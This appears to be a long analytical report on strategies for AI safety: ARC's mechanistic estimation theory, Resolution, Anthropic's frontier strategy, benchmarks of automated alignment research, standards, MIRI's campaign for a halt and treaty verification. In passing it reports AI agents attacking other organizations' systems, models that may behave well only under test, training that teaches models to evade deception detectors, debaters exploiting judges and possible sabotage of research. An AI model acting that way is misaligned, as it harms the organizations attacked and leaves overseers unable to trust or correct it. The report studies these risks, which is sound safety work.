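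This early account covers the intended users unusually well, but it assumes that the Center would find the ideas. The Center's current plan is mostly about finding them. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who came back as executive director, says the Center wants to find mechanistic explanations of how a neural network behaves in training and use them to predict its behavior in new situations. It would then use the predictions to define a better loss function, the score that training tries to reduce.

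Christiano presents this approach as a backup. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The backup depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than producing it through training, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

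Overall, he gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. This is close to the kind of figure Trazzi was looking for in 2025, and few organizations publish one.

Christiano also acknowledges one of the main arguments against his own project, which is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, but developers may still lose control because they apply them badly. A new theory would do little to prevent that.

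### Estimating the chance of an unseen disaster

One of the Center's ideas starts with a "catastrophe detector", an AI system that flags a model's catastrophic outputs. The developer wants to know how often the model would trigger it. Running the model on random inputs works for common events, but if a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, the developer would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how knowing the structure would help. Suppose the detector responds only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. The developer can estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million runs in total, without seeing a catastrophe. Training could then lower the estimate, even if the model had behaved perfectly on every training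 example.

Real networks won't divide so neatly. The Center expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, so an algorithm would have to use it. The Center's account is a better guide to whether people could read the explanations than Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, which describes the alignment methods that might result as "human-legible".

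The Center calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from a network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a program takes inputs of *n* bits, its structure suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred random inputs all produce 1. Sampling would give an average of about 1. The mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, which includes only the hundred checked cases and is almost zero for large *n*, until someone found a structural reason for the pattern. This would be too cautious for most programs, but it makes sense for a model that may be behaving well because it is being tested.

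The Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimate given a suitable explanation can be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same computing time. Sampling's expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs. The Center hopes that a method that always matches sampling would far outperform it on trained networks, because training creates a lot of structure to exploit.

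### Where the proof ends and engineering begins

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling in one simple case. They estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network in which numbers pass through a series of layers. The networks had random weights, as they do before training, and random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

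The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. It tracks the averages, how pairs of values vary together and, for more accuracy, departures from a bell curve. For a network with *n* units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. The algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², so its advantage grows with the width of the network. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error, and polynomial activation functions (the simple calculations applied between layers).

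Most networks use other activation functions, and Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on these by experiment. In networks 256 units wide, the best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The results for rare events matter most for safety, and here the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually have found no such events.

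The table follows the chain from this theorem to a safer frontier model.

| Step | Kind of work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average output of wide, random networks | Proof | Done, under the assumptions above |
| Handle standard activation functions and rare events | Experiment | Works well with four hidden layers |
| Handle deeper random networks | Algorithm design | Performance worsens as depth grows |
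| Handle trained networks | Theory, then algorithm design | Open |
| Handle real-world inputs | Theory and statistics | The Center has done little work on it |
| Define which behavior to reward | Philosophy and mathematics | Neglected, according to one of the Center's researchers |
| Train a frontier model against the estimate | Engineering | Only a toy demonstration exists |
| Use the method under competition | A developer's decision | Nothing to adopt yet |

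The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the Center's plan to a proof by induction, but covers only the base case, random networks. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation each time training changes the weights. This is much harder because training creates specific patterns that a random network would not have, and the algorithm would need to identify which of them to track.

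In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center admits that the Center doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of this step, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". The Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of unexplained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, and Christiano says explaining them would be a huge milestone. A model with a trillion parameters is more than 600 million times larger than any of them.

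A complete theory of trained networks would still leave a lot of engineering to do. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate one 16 units wide, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. On real hardware, their algorithms also often take longer than sampling, even when they need fewer operations. Someone would also have to build a catastrophe detector that a smarter model couldn't fool.

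### A former insider's objection

David Matolcsi worked on the Center's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of the agenda. One objection in Matolcsi (2025), *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that some facts have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which can't be derived from anything simpler. Some patterns therefore have to be taken as given when explaining the model. But "the model behaves well when asked" might then be taken as given too, and the explanation could miss that the model is deceptive.

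Jacob Hilton, who leads research at the Center under Christiano, agreed after some discussion that no realistic use in alignment could avoid this problem. He thought the problem would be easier to tackle once the Center had a working notion of explanation. In his view, the best argument for the agenda was a less ambitious goal, a formal framework that works convincingly on neural networks and would probably be useful for something.

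Christiano replied in 2026 that the Center now has a clearer answer. It aims to explain everything inside the computation and to accept only facts about the outside data as given. It would prefer those facts to be simple, like "Obama follows Barack", unlike "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a better answer than the Center had in 2025, and it makes failure easier to recognize. But as Christiano acknowledges, it moves the difficulty to the earlier steps, where the Center must now explain far more than it once planned. Matolcsi no longer follows the work closely enough to judge the reply. He had always thought the research had a decent chance of producing a useful practical technique, even if the full plan failed.

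### Resolution's portfolio

Resolution, which launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, is pursuing several theories at once. Its founders think most developers' alignment methods are reactive and, although they work, give little insight into whether or when they will fail. The founders want principled reasons to expect that good behavior in training and tests will carry over to long, large-scale tasks that people can't easily control. Without such reasons, they argue, developers will train a superintelligent system before anyone has grounds for confidence in it.

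This is a strong argument against being confident in existing methods, because the evidence that some alignment training carries over to new situations comes from models that people can still check. It is a weaker argument that those methods will fail. Christiano, who also works on theory, thinks it more likely than not that they could work in principle.

One of Resolution's bets is on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will end with a tolerably low chance of unsafe behavior if it has enough time and data. The process might be debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a less capable judge. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't plan to change that. It will make assumptions about training, prove theorems from them, and then try to make real training match the assumptions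 as closely as possible. The founders accept that the assumptions may never strictly hold. A developer would then need experiments to show how much the mismatch matters.

Some lines of research are meant to fill gaps in others. A proof that debate has a safe equilibrium doesn't help if practical training never reaches that equilibrium, and researchers might use learning theory to find out whether it does. Singular learning theory, the specialty of the Timaeus researchers who joined Resolution, might help developers decide when to intervene in training, but not what behavior to aim for. Oversight methods such as debate could specify that behavior.

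A portfolio of theories protects against the failure of any one of them, but not against problems they all share. Suppose Resolution makes five independent bets, each with a 10% chance of producing a sound method. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a sound method has only a 30% chance of being ready in time and adopted by a developer, the overall chance of success falls to about 12%. A sixth bet would raise it to 14%, while doubling the chance of timely adoption would raise it to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a theory group should spend some effort on its relations with developers.

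### Theory in the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute funds theoretical work through the Alignment Project, whose grants helped pay for the Center's work. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the first projects.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. Today's optimizers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible models will result. The new optimizer's behavior should follow a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and steer. Developers could replace their current optimizer with it if it performed as well on large models. The team plans to test it at a meaningful scale.

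The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and information shape the behavior of AI systems. Among other things, they ask what a system should remember or forget. Developers could use their results, and the work may also help policymakers write rules.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. Of the three projects, this one would probably require the most change from developers, who are competing to sell AI agents that act on their own.

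The institute asked shortlisted applicants to sharpen their theories of change, which few funders say they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the program's backers. Their support makes it more likely that someone at these companies will read the results, but it doesn't commit them to using any.

### Cost, time and competition

The Alignment Research Center hopes that finding an explanation will take about as much computing time as training the network. *Competing with sampling* calls this an "alignment tax of 100%" and a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. It would be small for humanity, but a developer with a fixed computing budget would have only half of it left for training, while a rival that skipped the explanation could use its whole budget to train a stronger model. Christiano says the Center is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. Even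 so, a developer might refuse to look for explanations unless its competitors had to as well, in which case this route would also depend on governments.

Time may be even scarcer than money. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the chance that superintelligence arrives within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch, so its work could easily come too late. Past experience is also discouraging. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early center of alignment theory, has moved away from technical research, and theory nonprofits have yet to influence frontier training, as Resolution's founders point out.

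Christiano answers that someone has to prepare for the case where existing methods fail. Slowing down AI might then provide months or a few years of extra time. He expects that period to be chaotic and people to be occupied with immediate threats, so he wants as much of the thinking as possible done beforehand. This is a good reason to fund some theory now, even if it will probably not be finished in time.

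Christiano now has a closer connection to a developer than most theorists do. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he will serve on the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk. The position should help him get OpenAI to consider a new method. But OpenAI's researchers would still have to make the method work, and Christiano would have a conflict of interest if the committee had to judge something his own organization invented.

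### What AI-found proofs change

The argument that mathematics is too slow for this route is much weaker than it once was. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution's founders cite this as a sign that AI may now be able to automate alignment research. Theorists who can state a problem precisely may now get an answer in weeks instead of decades.

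But Erdős had stated that problem precisely long before AI solved it, while alignment theorists often have no precise statement to work from. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It also wants to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, but according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has stated this goal as a well-defined conjecture.

An example from the same post shows that a proof may change little. The task is to estimate what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Assuming that even and odd counts are equally likely, and unrelated from one number to the next, gives an estimate of about half. The researcher notes that the second assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof of the hypothesis would better justify the estimate without changing it. It also wouldn't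 show the Center which assumptions suit a trained network.

Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say AI systems don't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. If a team spends 60% of its time proving things and 40% deciding what to prove, AI that made the proofs instantaneous would let it work 2.5 times as fast. That would be a large gain, but the team could still choose the wrong theorems to prove.

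The gain should be largest on tasks that are already well defined, such as extending Wu and colleagues' method to other kinds of network. The Center and the competition platform AIcrowd tested this with a public contest on estimating the outputs of random networks, with $100,000 in prizes. The organizers encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to learn how far AI can push a well-specified problem. Entrants could also use ordinary sampling, so the results will show whether mechanistic methods win when they are optional. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final round used 16-layer networks and closed on October 17.

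Resolution also claims that theory makes research easier to automate. AI agents can produce far more ideas than people can check. A team that uses both proofs and experiments has two ways to reject bad ideas, so it can safely let the agents explore more directions at once.

The claim is plausible, but experiments can also help without new theory. Anthropic's automated researchers found good fixes for ten known alignment problems through experiments alone, because each problem had a test that scored the results. Theory should help most where no trustworthy test exists, as with systems that can recognize tests or fool their judges. Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest, because errors in judgment are hard to catch.

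Results on small trained networks will be the most useful evidence for anyone deciding whether to keep funding this route. Christiano thinks that if the Center's bet fails, the Center has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Explaining the AlgZoo models would be an early success. Explaining the network that a chess program uses to evaluate positions would be much harder, and Christiano considers it perhaps halfway to explaining a language model. Resolution will be harder to judge because it can replace failed bets with new ones indefinitely. Its research directors could help by publishing what result would make them abandon each bet.

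## Checking the less common routes

A theory group has to persuade a developer to use its results. Anthropic's founders avoided that problem by starting their own developer, a strategy that fits none of the five main routes. Three other strategies don't fit either: some organizations expect AI systems to do the alignment research, some write safety standards for developers to meet, and some try to persuade the public and governments to halt development.

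### Building frontier models to make them safer

Anthropic explained its strategy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers would need such systems to study them. Some safety methods, such as debate between AI systems, work only on large models. Anthropic also expected that if future models are very dangerous, only tests on large models could prove it. Finally, the company wanted to apply new safety research to real products quickly.

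Anthropic admitted to "a difficult trade-off", because research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Research inside one company doesn't make other companies' models safer. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic's founders also expected competition on safety to push rivals to make their models safer, in a "race to the top". They thought powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded companies took part, so such companies had to stay at the frontier. Dubach, who worked through a dozen of Dario Amodei's interviews in the spring of 2026, thinks the claim about rivals is now doubtful.

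Anthropic has recently put more weight on rules for all developers. In June 2026 it urged developers to set up a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause if AI systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic also called for binding audits of frontier models alongside Amodei's essay. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause on its own in February, and it apparently no longer expects its example to be enough.

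The 2023 argument also doesn't justify everything Anthropic has done, because researchers who need to study powerful models can work close to the frontier without leading it. A critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. It later released models it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If each advance pushes competitors to move faster, Anthropic has to do enough good elsewhere to make up for that harm, and *Core views* offers no way to compare the harm with the good.

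Anthropic promised that if alignment proved essentially unsolvable, it would "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. To do this, it would have to campaign against its own main product. Anthropic warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, but it did not specify what evidence would convince it that alignment was unsolvable, which is another missing step.

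### Whether rivals follow

The claim that Anthropic influences its rivals is easier to test than many, because the dates when developers published their safety frameworks are public. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's. By December 2025 twelve developers had frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses all twelve against 65 criteria. But most of the frameworks came after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where governments obtained promises from developers to write them, so Anthropic can claim only part of the credit.

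A more recent case is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic decided to admit without waiting for other developers (Mills, *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach*, 2026). In November, OpenAI let in what Zvi Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators" (*AI #195*, 2026). These decisions are consistent with a race to the top, but after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had a strong reason to admit evaluators regardless of what Anthropic did.

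The order was reversed for pauses in training. OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's on September 2. Both companies had just discovered that their agents had attacked other organizations' systems, which probably explains the pauses better than one company following the other's example.

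Developers can quickly agree in principle to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Amodei's essay on slowing down appeared that day, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had already told reporters in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI with White House officials. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that OpenAI helped shape a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed. The signatories acknowledged that no developer could realistically slow down alone.

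Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any of the companies could in theory slow down at any time, yet the companies' proposals depend on joint action and, to some extent, regulation. None of these cases shows a rival making a sacrifice because Anthropic had made it first. Anthropic's example may still matter for practices that require less sacrifice, such as publishing a framework, and as a model for regulators.

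### Having AI systems do the alignment research

Frontier developers have long hoped that AI could help align its successors. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that making models more honest and easier to correct "makes it possible for AI systems to assist with alignment research". The same year, OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, but disbanded the team in 2024. Resolution is also investing heavily in automation.

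The plan works in cycles. A developer trains a model that is good at research and gives it alignment problems. People check its results and use the good ones to align a stronger model, which takes on harder problems. If this works, safety research can grow as fast as the supply of computing power, without waiting for training programs to produce more researchers. Some of the labor is already available. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to The Irish Times.

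Besides writing code, researchers need "taste", the judgment to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part that concerns experiments, using eight new AI research tasks, at least one of which was about making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end graphics processor for up to 40 hours, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

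Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. They compared 20 models with the best human attempt. Their main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed / processor hours the model needed

Both numbers refer to the same score, the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

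Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needs about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of time taken, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a good result has therefore improved much faster than their ability to exceed it.

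The results are impressive, but Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, reliable scores. Much alignment research has no such score, since nobody has a trusted measure of whether a model is secretly deceptive. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance with so few tasks, and the experts might also have slowed down, since they never tried the harder version.

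The models also did too little to rule out chance results. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This weakness would matter in safety work because a researcher who mistakes random variation for a real improvement may recommend a fix that does nothing.

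None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this is only weak evidence that people are more inventive than models. It mainly means that a good score on these tasks doesn't require a new idea, while solving an open alignment problem might.

Models do worse when the standard is human judgment about which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-generated proposals with the papers that people in four fields of AI later wrote. The models often found the directions a field was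 pursuing, but were much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Both benchmarks reward agreement with people, so a model could lose points for a better idea than the field's.

In a comment on *TASTE*, one of its creators distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify. This difference may be the most serious problem for the plan, because work on making AI more capable usually has clear scores and much safety work doesn't. The same AI researchers could therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but earlier superintelligence would leave less time for alignment research, however much of it AI does.

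### Checking work by systems that nobody trusts yet

Developers who rely on this plan need a way to check research done by AI systems that they aren't sure they can trust. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a March talk on this problem by Aleksandr Bowkis of the UK AI Security Institute. Even a well-intentioned AI agent can produce research that looks plausible but is wrong, and people and other agents may not easily notice the errors. The problem gets worse if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

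A second review helps less when both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose 10 of 100 AI-written results are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, leaving 2. A second reviewer who is just as good and makes unrelated mistakes would leave 0.4 on average. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and overlooks the same errors, 2 remain.

TasteVal's safeguards have this weakness. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating, including in runs by Opus 5.5 itself, and manually confirmed whatever it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the leading models. That is reassuring for tasks with explicit rules, but nobody systematically looked for cheating the auditor missed.

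Researchers are working on better checks, including debate. At the workshop, Rory Greig of Google DeepMind reported that debate can make it harder for a model to manipulate an AI judge during training. But Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK institute found that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic biases. Reading a model's internal activity might help too, but Stefan Heimersheim, also of Google DeepMind, showed that training a model against a deception detector can teach it to evade the detector.

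A developer could test its checks by planting known errors in research and counting how many its reviewers catch. This would measure how often reviewers miss honest mistakes, but it would be less informative about sabotage, because a model could sabotage research with errors unlike the planted ones. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on problems that already had tests, so anyone who claims that the rest of alignment can be automated should explain what will replace those tests.

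### Writing the standard that others must meet

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI opened the March workshop by arguing that the main obstacle to coordination on AI safety is the lack of a clear, shared standard for what counts as a safe AI system. Without one, companies and governments can't hold one another to account. Gleave proposed borrowing from civil and nuclear engineering and judging safety methods on assurance, auditability and efficiency. This would mean building systems from separate modules, using rules of thumb that experiments have confirmed, and testing the whole system rigorously. He thinks the field already has usable tools, such as layered defenses and probes that detect deception inside a model, but is largely failing to use them.

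According to ARI (2026), the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Without knowing the criteria, developers can't prepare to meet them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are stopping the right models.

Several groups are trying to write the missing document. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to work on an American standard through INCITS, a technical standards committee. James Gealy of the nonprofit SaferAI co-edits a European standard on AI risk management and edits an international one on attempts to make models misbehave, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). OpenAI is supporting the Appia Foundation, which it expects to create "a shared technical language" for national and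 international institutions (OpenAI, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*).

Experts can draft a standard themselves, but a legislature, regulator or large customer has to adopt it, and somebody has to enforce it. Europe has gone furthest, with a code of practice that an EU AI Office official described at the workshop as a source of enforceable requirements. In the United States, three states require safety frameworks, and ARI wants Congress to set minimum federal standards for what the frameworks contain. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which a federal law would regulate, have each published a blueprint for one.

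Enforcement needs staff as well as legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint that would require the government to assess models before release. It warned that the rule would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency responsible. The blueprint relies on private assessors, who would have to build a new industry. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thought government assessors might be faster and more independent. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University favors independent verification organizations, supported by liability law, insurance and government purchasing rules. Insurers and purchasers could apply pressure before Congress acts, but only to developers that need their insurance or business.

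Gleave's argument is strongest where the tools work but nobody requires them. It is weaker for loss of control, where a standard would have to specify tests that models may recognize as tests. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University is using game theory to look for tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. Until such tests exist, a standard could make developers look for known dangers and record what they find, but meeting it would not prove that a model was safe.

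Agreeing on a definition also doesn't remove the incentive to ignore it. Anthropic wrote down demanding security requirements and then decided it could not meet them alone. Someone judging a standards project should therefore ask which body has agreed to consider the draft and what would happen to a developer that failed to comply.

### Persuading the public and governments to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its strategy more than once. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, soon concluded that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It later worked on building a research community and on theory, and in 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy program. By the end of 2020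 its leaders considered that program largely a failure.

In a strategy update around the start of 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI gave two main reasons. First, it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Second, the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction, including a magazine article by Yudkowsky and a statement signed by the heads of leading AI companies. MIRI still thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

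MIRI states its aim more directly than almost any other organization. It wants to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its fallback is for governments that won't agree to a halt now to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to impose one later. Politicians would have to commit to less, and the off switch could be ready if a disaster changes their minds.

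Others have since joined the campaign. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

Many people doubt that a halt is attainable. They argue that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on and gain a military and economic advantage. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026) calls a safer course technically feasible but notes that American developers disagree with their own government, and that America disagrees with China. MIRI has answered with a memo collecting Chinese statements since 2017 that signal willingness to cooperate on AI governance. Such statements are a reason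 to open negotiations, but they are easy for a government to make and don't show that it would let inspectors in.

Other critics think the campaign does harm. One commenter on MIRI's update predicted that it would fail to gain much political influence but "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". That would leave the world with neither a halt nor a solution. The update includes a dissent from someone at MIRI who agreed with a short campaign for regulation but thought the institute was better at research. The dissenter expected more benefit over the next one to three years from influencing decision-makers at AI developers and building scientific agreement about the risks.

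A halt would also delay whatever good advanced AI could do, and MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Its proposed halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious people. But MIRI concedes that regulators may find it hard to tell when that point has come. This is the least developed step in its plan, and governments may hesitate to accept a ban now if nobody knows how to end it.

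It is too early to know how much MIRI has achieved. Calls for a slowdown in 2026 went much further than MIRI could have expected in 2023. But they came after AI agents had attacked real companies, and most asked for a slower pace rather than a worldwide shutdown. MIRI could look for evidence of its influence by asking legislators and their staff what first persuaded them and when.

### Verifying an agreement between states

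Rival governments would keep to a halt only if each could check that the others had stopped. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team draft a treaty meant to allow such checks. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, but people could still use today's safe applications. Inspectors would track the specialized chips that training requires and verify what their owners used them for.

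The inspectors would have to be thorough. Suppose a country hides 10,000 advanced chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days they would complete about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. The world has millions of such chips, so missing even 1% of them could defeat the agreement.

Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation, so counting chips isn't enough. The draft also bans research that would advance superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. This ban is harder to verify, since a few people with laptops can work on an algorithm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification has its own risks, including leaks of sensitive information.

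Few people work on verification compared with testing models. At the March workshop, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative presented a framework for international agreements with specific red lines. The employees behind Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, as The Standard reports in *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Any verifiable pause of the kind Anthropic has proposed would need similar tools. Work on verification could therefore be useful even if governments reject a full halt, as long as they want some kind of limit.

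### Combining routes

Most organizations follow several routes at once, and the work for one can help another. MIRI campaigns for a halt and designs the inspections that would make one credible. The petition Pacing the Frontier was supported by Encode AI, an advocacy group, and Guidelight AI Standards, whose expertise in standards could help turn it into rules. Anthropic builds models, develops safety methods, publishes evidence of danger and asks for regulation. Its experience as a developer makes that evidence more detailed.

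Some routes conflict when an organization combines them. An organization that criticizes a developer in public may also need that developer's permission to study its models. METR's pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 depended on access that Anthropic granted for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Readers can't tell from this disclosure whether Anthropic changed anything important.

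METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reports and kept its access, so needing access doesn't always silence an evaluator. But an evaluator can soften its conclusions without being asked, because it wants to be invited back. MIRI doesn't need to be invited back, so it can call for Anthropic to shut down, but it has to argue from what developers choose to publish. Its demands may also make developers less willing to listen, which would undermine the influence on their decision-makers that the dissenter at MIRI hoped for.

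It is easier for two organizations to split these jobs than for one to do both, as long as the evaluator publishes enough for the critic to use. An organization that does both can reduce the conflict by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, that the developer may correct facts and remove secrets but not change conclusions. It can also keep its own draft and disclose how many substantive changes the developer requested.

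## Judging which routes are over- or under-represented

Even if every organization divides its own work sensibly, the field can put too many people on one route and too few on another. Funders and job seekers often hear that AI safety has too much interpretability research or too many evaluations. Nobody can check such a complaint without knowing what the speaker is counting and how much would be enough.

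### Four ways to measure a share

Claims in published documents are the easiest thing to count, but the count doesn't measure how many people work on each route, because a claim takes one sentence to write whether three people work on it or 300. The table shows an invented field with 40 claims and 200 staff.

| Route | Claims | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Inform developers' decisions | 8 | 90 |
| Build methods for developers to adopt | 8 | 70 |
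| Give warning evidence | 8 | 20 |
| Train researchers | 8 | 15 |
| Achieve a theoretical breakthrough | 8 | 5 |

Organizations claim each route equally often, but 80% of staff work on the first two routes and only 2.5% work on theory. A count of claims shows which benefits organizations want credit for, so a donor who uses it to judge where effort goes will be badly misled.

Staff numbers measure effort more directly but are harder to divide between routes. METR's sentence about informing the public, governments and companies contains three claims, and the same employees do the work behind all of them. A headcount also gives a research lead and a new graduate equal weight, and it leaves out the growing share of research that AI agents do.

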